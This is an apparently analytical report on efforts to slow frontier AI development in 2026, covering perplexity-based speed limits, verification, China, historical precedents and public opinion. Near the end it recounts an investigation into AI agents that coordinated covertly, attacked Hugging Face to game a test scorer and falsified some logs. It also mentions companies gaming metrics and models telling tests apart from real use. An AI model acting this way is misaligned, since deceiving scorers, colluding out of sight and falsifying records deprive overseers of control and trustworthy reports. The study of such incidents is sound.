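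Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support. This explains why there is no joint agreement, but not why Anthropic waits 14 days instead of 60, since a company can legally take longer over its own work. The government could also remove most of the legal obstacle without waiting for Congress, but it had not done so by early December.

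### What a speed limit would measure

Even with legal permission, the companies would have to decide what counts as going too fast. In November, Pachocki made the most concrete proposal. Developers would adopt common limits based on how well their models predict text, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Developers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as picking at random from eight words.

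Loss has advantages as a measure. It has kept falling steadily while models have mastered one benchmark after another, and lower loss has come with better reasoning, mathematics and hacking. It is also a number, which is harder to dispute than a company's opinion that its model is safe.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that a limit based on loss alone would have serious gaps. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Loss doesn't measure any of that improvement. The scores below, which combine results from many tests, come from Kaplan's post as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

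| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. It would also give companies a reason to shift effort toward reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this shift would be dangerous, because a model that earns rewards for the wrong behaviour can learn the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

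A company could also cheat by deliberately worsening its model's perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If one word in 500 of ordinary text contains a Z and the model gives each of those words a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, its perplexity would rise from 8 to about 12.6, yet it would be almost as useful as before. An inspector who knew the trick could catch it, but Kaplan thinks companies could worsen their figures in many such ways while giving up almost nothing.

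Pachocki had named several weaknesses himself. Companies train on different text, so their figures are hard to compare, and nobody knows how low loss can go or which level is dangerous. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project still think a simple ban on lower perplexity for the next few months would be good, though worse than other ways of pacing. That seems right, since a measure that companies can evade in a year may still be useful for the few months they say they want.

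Kaplan would combine loss with the finished model's overall ability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already proposed publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. More measures make cheating harder, but they also give the companies more to disagree about. By 8 December, OpenAI and Anthropic still differed on the unit of measurement and the point at which to slow down, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026).

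Older measures of AI progress are becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A practical advantage of a waiting period is that it needs none of these measures, only a record of when a model finished training and when researchers began to use it.

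### Checking compliance, and companies outside the agreement

In June, Anthropic called for a slowdown that companies could verify and pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Scientific American said the proposal gave few specifics, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that it was "a genuine call to slow down".

A slowdown in AI development would be harder to verify than the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from each side watched the other. Missiles are large, and their destruction is permanent. A training run takes place in a building full of chips that look the same whether they are serving customers, testing a model's safety or training its successor. An inspector could find the building from its electricity use, but would need the company's records, or special equipment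 on the chips, to know what they were doing. Embedded evaluators can read the records of a company that invites them in, but they cannot find a data centre that nobody has told them about.

Some developers have not joined in at all, and their number could grow. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. One of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million. A frontier developer spends far more than this on staff, failed experiments and other chips, and it keeps its methods secret. But many large companies and most governments could afford the final training run.

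Models that anyone can download also make a joint slowdown harder, because no agreement can recall them once people have copies. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 for download in late October, and Amazon released Ergo the same way on 1 December. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo completed 65% of the tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85% at ten times the cost.

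Competition from followers limits how long the leaders can slow down, but slowing down can still be useful. Followers learn from the leaders' published research and often train on the answers the leaders' models give. If the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy and may slow down too. A pause of several years would probably attract new competitors, but a company that is a year behind would still be behind after a pause of several months.

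### China

Amodei's case for pacing depends on how far ahead the United States is. If American companies slowed down for longer than their lead lasts, Chinese developers would build the dangerous systems first, which he regards as worse than the present race. He therefore wants to combine the slowdown with export controls on chips, which would hold China back and give the United States more time.

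How long American developers can slow down before losing their lead depends on the speeds of both sides. If they have a lead equal to six months of progress at today's speed and drop to half speed, Chinese developers working at full speed catch up after 12 months. If export controls reduce Chinese developers to three-quarters of full speed, they need 24 months, and at half speed they never catch up. With this lead, a moderate slowdown can therefore last a year or more even without Chinese cooperation, while a complete halt would use up the lead in six months if Chinese developers continued at full speed.

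Mowshowitz, who often criticises Amodei for doing too little, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Theft could wipe out that advantage, so the 18,000 security repairs at Anthropic have some bearing on how long the United States can wait.

On 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that the United States should not pause AI development unless China did too. He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). A week earlier he had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so he had become more willing to seek a pause. He thinks a more likely outcome is a slowdown in which democracies restrict themselves and constrain China, while China limits its own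 AI because the Communist Party sees it as a threat to its power.

China could plausibly join a slowdown. Its government already requires companies to register chatbots and pass them through a security assessment before public release, and it could order developers to slow down more easily than an American president could. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The same month, Chinese scientists including the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in Shanghai in calling for international red lines that countries could verify. However, the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments were slow to publish safety frameworks.

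Amodei's proposal for a joint pause is in tension with his wish to keep American export controls on chips. China is behind, and a joint pause would freeze it in second place. If Washington offers the pause while tightening the controls, Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that the real purpose is to keep China there. To get an agreement, the American government would probably have to offer something in return, and the most obvious thing China would want is looser export controls. Beijing responded to Amodei's proposal within two days, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

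The two governments have taken one small step. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline does not slow AI development, but it could keep one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, and it gives officials on both sides somebody to talk to. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later.

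### Schemes that researchers designed earlier

The companies already had a model for coordination in a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed in 2023. Several of its five steps resemble what happened three years later.

| Step in the 2023 scheme | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers test models for dangerous capabilities | Companies and outside evaluators did this |
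| A developer whose model fails pauses some of its work | OpenAI paused or delayed training twice, after incidents |
| Rivals learn of the failure and pause related work | Anthropic investigated its own incidents, but there was no joint pause |
| Developers study the danger and add safeguards | Both companies did some of this |
| Work resumes only when models meet agreed safety thresholds | Each company decided for itself |

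The missing steps all involve a rival. Alaga and Schuett expected this difficulty and described four versions of their scheme, in which companies would pause under public pressure alone, sign an agreement with each other, hire the same auditor, or follow a law. They also warned that the agreement might break competition law. The arrangements of 2026 are closest to the public-pressure version, though METR's work at both companies is a first sign of a shared auditor. That version may be the easiest to adopt because each company would sign a contract only with the auditor, but a court could still treat a set of identical contracts as one agreement.

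The scheme's advantage over a general speed limit is that no developer has to slow down until a test reveals a particular danger, so the burden in ordinary times is low. Its weakness is that it relies on tests to find the danger, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence far too dangerous to build with present methods, published a much stricter plan in November 2025. Its researchers drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Because the two countries do not trust each other, each would have to register its AI chips, keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility, and let inspectors check how the chips were used.

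Chip tracking can reveal secret projects that embedded evaluators might miss. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could record new chips as they leave the factory. Finding the millions already in use would be harder. The 10²⁴ limit is about a hundredth of the computing used to train some recent frontier models, but better methods keep reducing the computing a model needs. If that amount fell by three-quarters every year, a developer could match those models within the limit in a little over three years. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

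Its drafters admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Everything the companies did in 2026 was tiny compared with the drafters' plan. But the embedded evaluators and the hotline, neither of which existed before September, would be useful if governments ever wanted something stronger.

### Whether development has slowed

The companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in the listings of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.2 that month, before it announced its limits.

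These releases do not show that anyone broke a promise. Developers probably did much of the work on the autumn models before Amodei's essay or soon after it, because they finish training a model weeks or months before releasing it. Anthropic's delay will have no visible effect until 2027, when the company releases its next model later than it otherwise would have.

The available measurements show no slowdown either. OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss show what Larsen and colleagues call "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so, and METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that speed, a company that delays for six weeks loses about as much progress as it would have lost in 12 weeks before. But if OpenAI and Google keep their schedules, Anthropic's delay will mostly change which company is in front, and the next level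 of capability will arrive at nearly the same time.

So the steps taken up to early December have probably delayed AI development by a few weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. The competition view predicts most of this. The companies gave evaluators access, which took little time, and Anthropic accepted a delay that it could hope to make up. They left longer waits and common limits to a law or an agreement that would bind everyone.

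The competition view is less able to explain the slow progress on measures that would have required almost no sacrifice from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would slow down if others did, both have METR on the premises, and both know that a waiting period is easy to check. Either could have publicly offered to wait 60 days as soon as the other agreed to do the same, and asked the Justice Department whether it objected. The company making the offer would lose nothing if its rival refused, and the offer would show which of them was serious about slowing down.

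## Whether warnings or accidents lead to action

Governments have sometimes restricted dangerous technologies between two years and several decades after scientists warned about them. These cases help show whether the small steps that AI developers took in 2026 could lead to stronger measures.

### Four earlier warnings

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper arguing that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but no treaty limited CFCs until the Montreal Protocol of September 1987.

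The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, credits the treaty to years of preparation. The United Nations Environment Programme had already set up a forum for negotiation, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support limits because it had profitable alternatives. But the prospect of regulation also helped to create those alternatives. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market.

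The US government also estimated that the treaty would bring the country benefits worth more than a hundred times its cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The cuts would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had made them. In the two-company game described earlier, this corresponds to a loss so large that a company should slow down whatever its rival does.

Biologists got a rule much faster. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Berg's group feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume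 with precautions that matched the danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, and researchers who broke them could lose their grants.

Those guidelines soon affected a race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team had to borrow a maximum-security laboratory at a British military site in 1978. The start-up Genentech, which did not depend on NIH money, built the gene chemically, avoided the strictest precautions and won. By then experiments had suggested that the danger was much smaller than Berg's group had feared, and NIH was relaxing its rules.

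Warnings about greenhouse gases have achieved much less. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding limits on rich countries' emissions. It took effect in 2005, without the United States. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers almost every country, but each one chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from just under 20 billion tonnes in 1979 to about 38 billion in 2025.

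Scientists warned about nuclear weapons before anyone had used one. In June 1945 James Franck and six other scientists on the American bomb project urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They predicted an arms race and thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

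In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs under the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Americans wanted inspections and penalties in place before they disarmed, while the Soviets wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. China would likely raise a similar objection to a joint pause in AI, that it would preserve the American lead.

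Apart from a 1959 treaty on Antarctica, the first binding limit on nuclear weapons was the test ban of August 1963. Fallout from tests had alarmed the public since 1954, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments. The treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to permit. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

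| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Greenhouse gases | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | June 1974 | July 1974 | 1979 | June 1945 |
| First widely binding rule | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Guidelines for NIH-funded researchers, 1976 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Test ban, 1963 |
| Delay | 13 years | 2 years | 18 years, or 26 until it took effect | 18 years |
| What ended the delay | The ozone hole, US diplomacy and DuPont's change of side | The scientists' own pause | Mounting evidence, with no decisive event | Fallout and the Cuban crisis |
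| Who bore the cost | A few chemical companies and their customers | The scientists who gave the warning | Fuel producers and nearly everyone who uses energy | Rival armed forces |
| Was there a substitute? | For some uses at once, for others within years | Yes, safer laboratories and weakened bacteria | Expensive at first, much cheaper later | Underground tests, but nothing to replace the bomb |
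| Could others check compliance? | Yes, from production and trade records | Partly, through funders and colleagues | Mostly, but with weak penalties | Yes above ground, not reliably below it |

### What the faster cases had in common

In the two faster cases, only a small number of people had to change what they did, and the changes were relatively small. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and only a few hundred laboratories could work with recombinant DNA. Both groups could also continue their work in a modified form, with biologists still doing experiments and DuPont still selling gases for refrigerators.

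Governments can estimate a country's carbon emissions fairly well from its fuel statistics, but this did not stop emissions from rising. Being able to check compliance mattered more for nuclear weapons, because each side thought the other would gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

AI is like CFCs in that only a few companies can build the most capable models, and like recombinant DNA in that some of the people giving the warning would lose from a slowdown. But the rivalry between the United States and China and the difficulty of detecting secret work are closer to the nuclear case. AI is also becoming more like fossil fuels as more businesses come to depend on it. A company can offer its existing models as a substitute for stronger ones, but that will not satisfy an investor who has paid for the stronger ones.

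Berg's group stopped its own work before asking others to do the same. It could do this because its members were mostly university scientists who stood to lose a few months' work, and commercial genetic engineering barely existed. By 1978 the same pause would have been much harder to arrange. For the same reason, many AI researchers would have found it easier to slow down in 2015 than in 2026, although they knew less then about what to guard against.

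Binding rules on AI came fairly quickly. The first big open letter appeared in March 2023, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 29 months later. Only the recombinant DNA guidelines came sooner after their warning. But governments may adopt a first binding rule long before they do enough. The EU's rules let developers train stronger models as long as they manage the risks, whereas the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their production of the main CFCs, and countries agreed three years later to end it altogether.

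### Disasters and the political agenda

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland studied the effects of such events in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared news coverage and debate in the US Congress before and after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that disasters often draw more attention to a problem, but that the effect depends on whether an organised group is ready to use that attention. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers came to hearings with proposals. No comparable group existed for hurricanes at the time, and they led to less discussion of how to prevent damage.

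A disaster can break a political deadlock. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland examined whether governments learn from such events as well as react to them, using cases that included aviation security and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concluded that learning is possible but far from guaranteed, and that many of the policies adopted after a disaster had been proposed before it.

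Two nuclear accidents support the point about preparation. The Option Space compares the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania with the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. The American accident released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. US regulators tightened their rules, and the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, but no treaty followed. After Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, countries agreed on two binding conventions within five months. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and knew how to draft treaties.

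The severity of a disaster does not determine how strong the response will be. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. The Chernobyl conventions were also modest, requiring countries to notify each other of accidents and to help when asked, but they set no rules for building safe reactors. The AI hotline between Washington and Beijing is a similarly modest step.

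### What happens when there is no sudden disaster

Many technologies do harm slowly, and nobody can point to the day when the harm became obvious. The European Environment Agency collected such cases in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume report. The first volume, published in 2001, had 14 case studies, and the second, in 2013, had 20 more. The agency asked specialists to work out when the first credible warning appeared, what governments and companies did about it, and what losses resulted from their actions or delays.

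Asbestos is one of the clearest examples. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers, but the European Union did not agree to ban it until 1999. The agency found that regulators in many of the cases had waited for very strong proof of harm while accepting weak evidence of safety. They often overlooked what workers and other non-specialists knew, and were slow to look for alternatives. The agency recommended more long-term monitoring, regulators independent of the industry, and action before the evidence is complete.

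This fits some of the history of AI. Researchers described deceptive or uncontrolled systems for years before a serious incident, and opponents of regulation asked for more proof. But these case studies are limited as evidence for precaution, because the editors mostly chose dangers that had turned out to be real.

The second volume tried to correct for this. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, and judged that only four were. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, which vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Their review is good evidence that critics exaggerate how often regulators overreact. It can't show what share of warnings are right, because some of the 88 risks were still uncertain and the list left out the many warnings that no regulator acted on.

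### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember the warnings that authorities ignored before a disaster, but tend to forget those that proved wrong or that somebody heeded in time. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years fixing computer systems that could not handle the new date. Few failed, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented.

An invented example shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 30 are right. Authorities act on 15 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, and ignore the other 75. Of the ignored warnings, 15 lead to disasters and become famous. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think that authorities always ignore correct warnings and that ignoring a warning always ends badly. In this example, authorities act on half of the correct warnings, and only 20% of the ignored warnings lead to disasters.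 A 20% chance of a disaster can still be a very good reason to act.

The four historical cases are also famous, and their outcomes are debatable. Recombinant DNA may be a model of caution or a false alarm that scientists corrected quickly. The experiments biologists feared proved fairly safe, so they can't be sure how much the early precautions achieved. If the danger was always small, the case is weak evidence of how people would handle a large one.

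Researchers can reduce this bias by starting from a list of incidents instead of choosing memorable ones. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses this method to study whether legal duties take effect when an AI system harms someone. It identifies 1,123 relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026 in a public database and narrows them to 480. The sample still contains only failures that became public, so it misses problems that companies fixed quietly or never noticed.

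### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and use flaws in software. It intended to keep the agents isolated from each other, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks.

OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could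 trick it into passing them.

The agents cooperated more than the investigators had expected. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the others useful information. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Many agents also looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale.

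The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. They did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned repairs or earlier incidents during training. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact unpublished information, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted every important redaction. They also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

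The main findings are nevertheless hard to dismiss, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to let outsiders exaggerate its failure and published its own account on the same day. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she had expected a few separate escapes but found an organised group. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is one investigator's impression, and nobody has a way to measure that distance.

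The attack was a weak focusing event in some respects. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. The public also learned about it in stages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced the attack in July, described the agents' secret messages at a security conference on 5 August, and released a 37-page technical report on 26 August.

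Before the July attack, METR had already documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies in which agents clearly acted against their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hardly anyone outside the field had noticed. The July attack probably got more attention because of its scale and because it hit another company.

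### What changed minds in 2026

The attack, the warnings that had built up since 2023, and the approaching election could each explain why company leaders and politicians took AI risk more seriously that autumn. The order of events helps to distinguish between these explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI for an international body | The shift began before the attack |
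| July | 1,171 employees ask for tools to slow AI down | They acted before the full story of the attack was known |
| August | OpenAI pauses training and starts again by 28 August | The attack brought a short halt |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | The attack was one of two stated reasons |
| 29 September | A Senate bill on AI safety fails | Neither the attack nor the coming election was enough to pass a law |
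| 30 November | Anthropic limits its own development | No new incident caused it |

The first of Amodei's two reasons was faster AI progress. The attack showed that agents could organise against their developer's wishes, and faster progress meant that the next group might be far more capable, so each made the other more alarming. He also wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it, which is how people in the nuclear industry came to treat accidents at each other's plants.

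Martin gives a wider explanation, citing the attack, evidence that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons, and the cumulative effect of more scientists giving warnings and more people using AI. The earlier warnings also shaped what happened after the attack. Mowshowitz records in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August and quoted their own promises to stop if they could not control their models. Sanders could not have written that letter without those promises, but none of the three companies agreed to an extended pause.

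Public opinion explains less of the shift, because most of the worry predated the attack. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in late June, just before the attack. That figure had risen from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and had barely changed since.

Opinions about speed changed little too. In a Fox News poll in January, 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late September, 64% of adults thought so, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Different wording or a different sample could easily account for the five-point difference. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used identical wording before and after the attack and found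 little change in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 53% in September.

Fear of extinction has changed more, but it has both fallen and risen. YouGov found in 2023 that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* reported that the figure was 36% by late 2024. It rose again in 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who were worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The comparison spans three years, so it can't show how much of the rise followed the attack.

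Worry about AI also does not always become political pressure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll that ended on 3 June in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A politician who ignored AI would have lost few votes over it. By October, data centres were a prominent subject in major races, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, but this mostly reflected local complaints.

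The election still helps explain what politicians did. AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly and that only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling it. The president therefore had a reason to drop the word "hoax" and set up a task force a month before the vote. But neither party had much reason to rush a law through, since 39% of adults trusted neither to do a good job on AI and those who chose a party split almost evenly.

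On balance, the attack and faster progress best explain why executives called for restraint in September. Years of warnings explain why proposals for evaluators and pacing were ready by then, and the election mainly affected what politicians said. This judgment relies heavily on people's own accounts of their motives, and nobody can know for certain what would have happened in 2026 without the attack. Anthropic's call in June suggests that some of the change would have come anyway, perhaps later and with less support from rivals.

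### Whether a clearer warning will come

Some people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, an event that reveals an extreme danger without causing a global catastrophe. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) calls the idea that such an event would persuade the public without further effort a fantasy. Birkland's research supports this objection, since it finds that a disaster is most useful to groups that have already organised.

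*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out what an event would need to change policy. It would have to happen early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, and surprise people. They would have to blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development. A workable policy would also have to be available.

Many likely disasters would fail at least one of these tests. Investigators might never learn whether someone had used AI to design a virus, just as they still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. After a cyberattack, people might want more AI for defence. The response to an attack also seems to depend more on visible disruption than on the attackers' technical skill. Hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine for a few hours in 2015 made little impression abroad, while the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the United States and prompted a White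 House response.

By the same criteria, the Hugging Face attack did well on surprise and blame. The Option Space predicted that it would be hard to prove an AI system had caused a particular harm, but OpenAI's own records left little doubt in this case. The attack made little impression on ordinary people, who lost nothing by it, and it produced more backlash among specialists than among voters. Quinnipiac University found that 52% of Americans still worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

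*Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that there may never be a warning that produces an adequate response, which it defines as an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI. By that standard, even the Montreal Protocol would have counted as a failure in 1987, when it only halved production. *Warning shots* argues more hopefully that concern can build up without a disaster and has grown very fast since the start of 2026. Concern does seem to have grown that way among researchers and politicians, but Pew's figures show no such growth among the public up to June.

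Cotra thinks the July attack might be the last clear warning. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She expects that by early 2027 more capable agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that a company might cover up what it found. If she is right, a policy of waiting for better evidence could fail, because later incidents could be more dangerous and less visible.

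This makes it more valuable to look for small warnings before a large one arrives. METR has asked companies to log every serious case of misbehaviour by their agents and to let outsiders investigate the worst. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) proposes a framework for tracking such warnings and reporting them to policymakers. Aviation already works this way. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report near misses in confidence to a NASA programme, so regulators can learn that a runway is dangerous before there is a crash.
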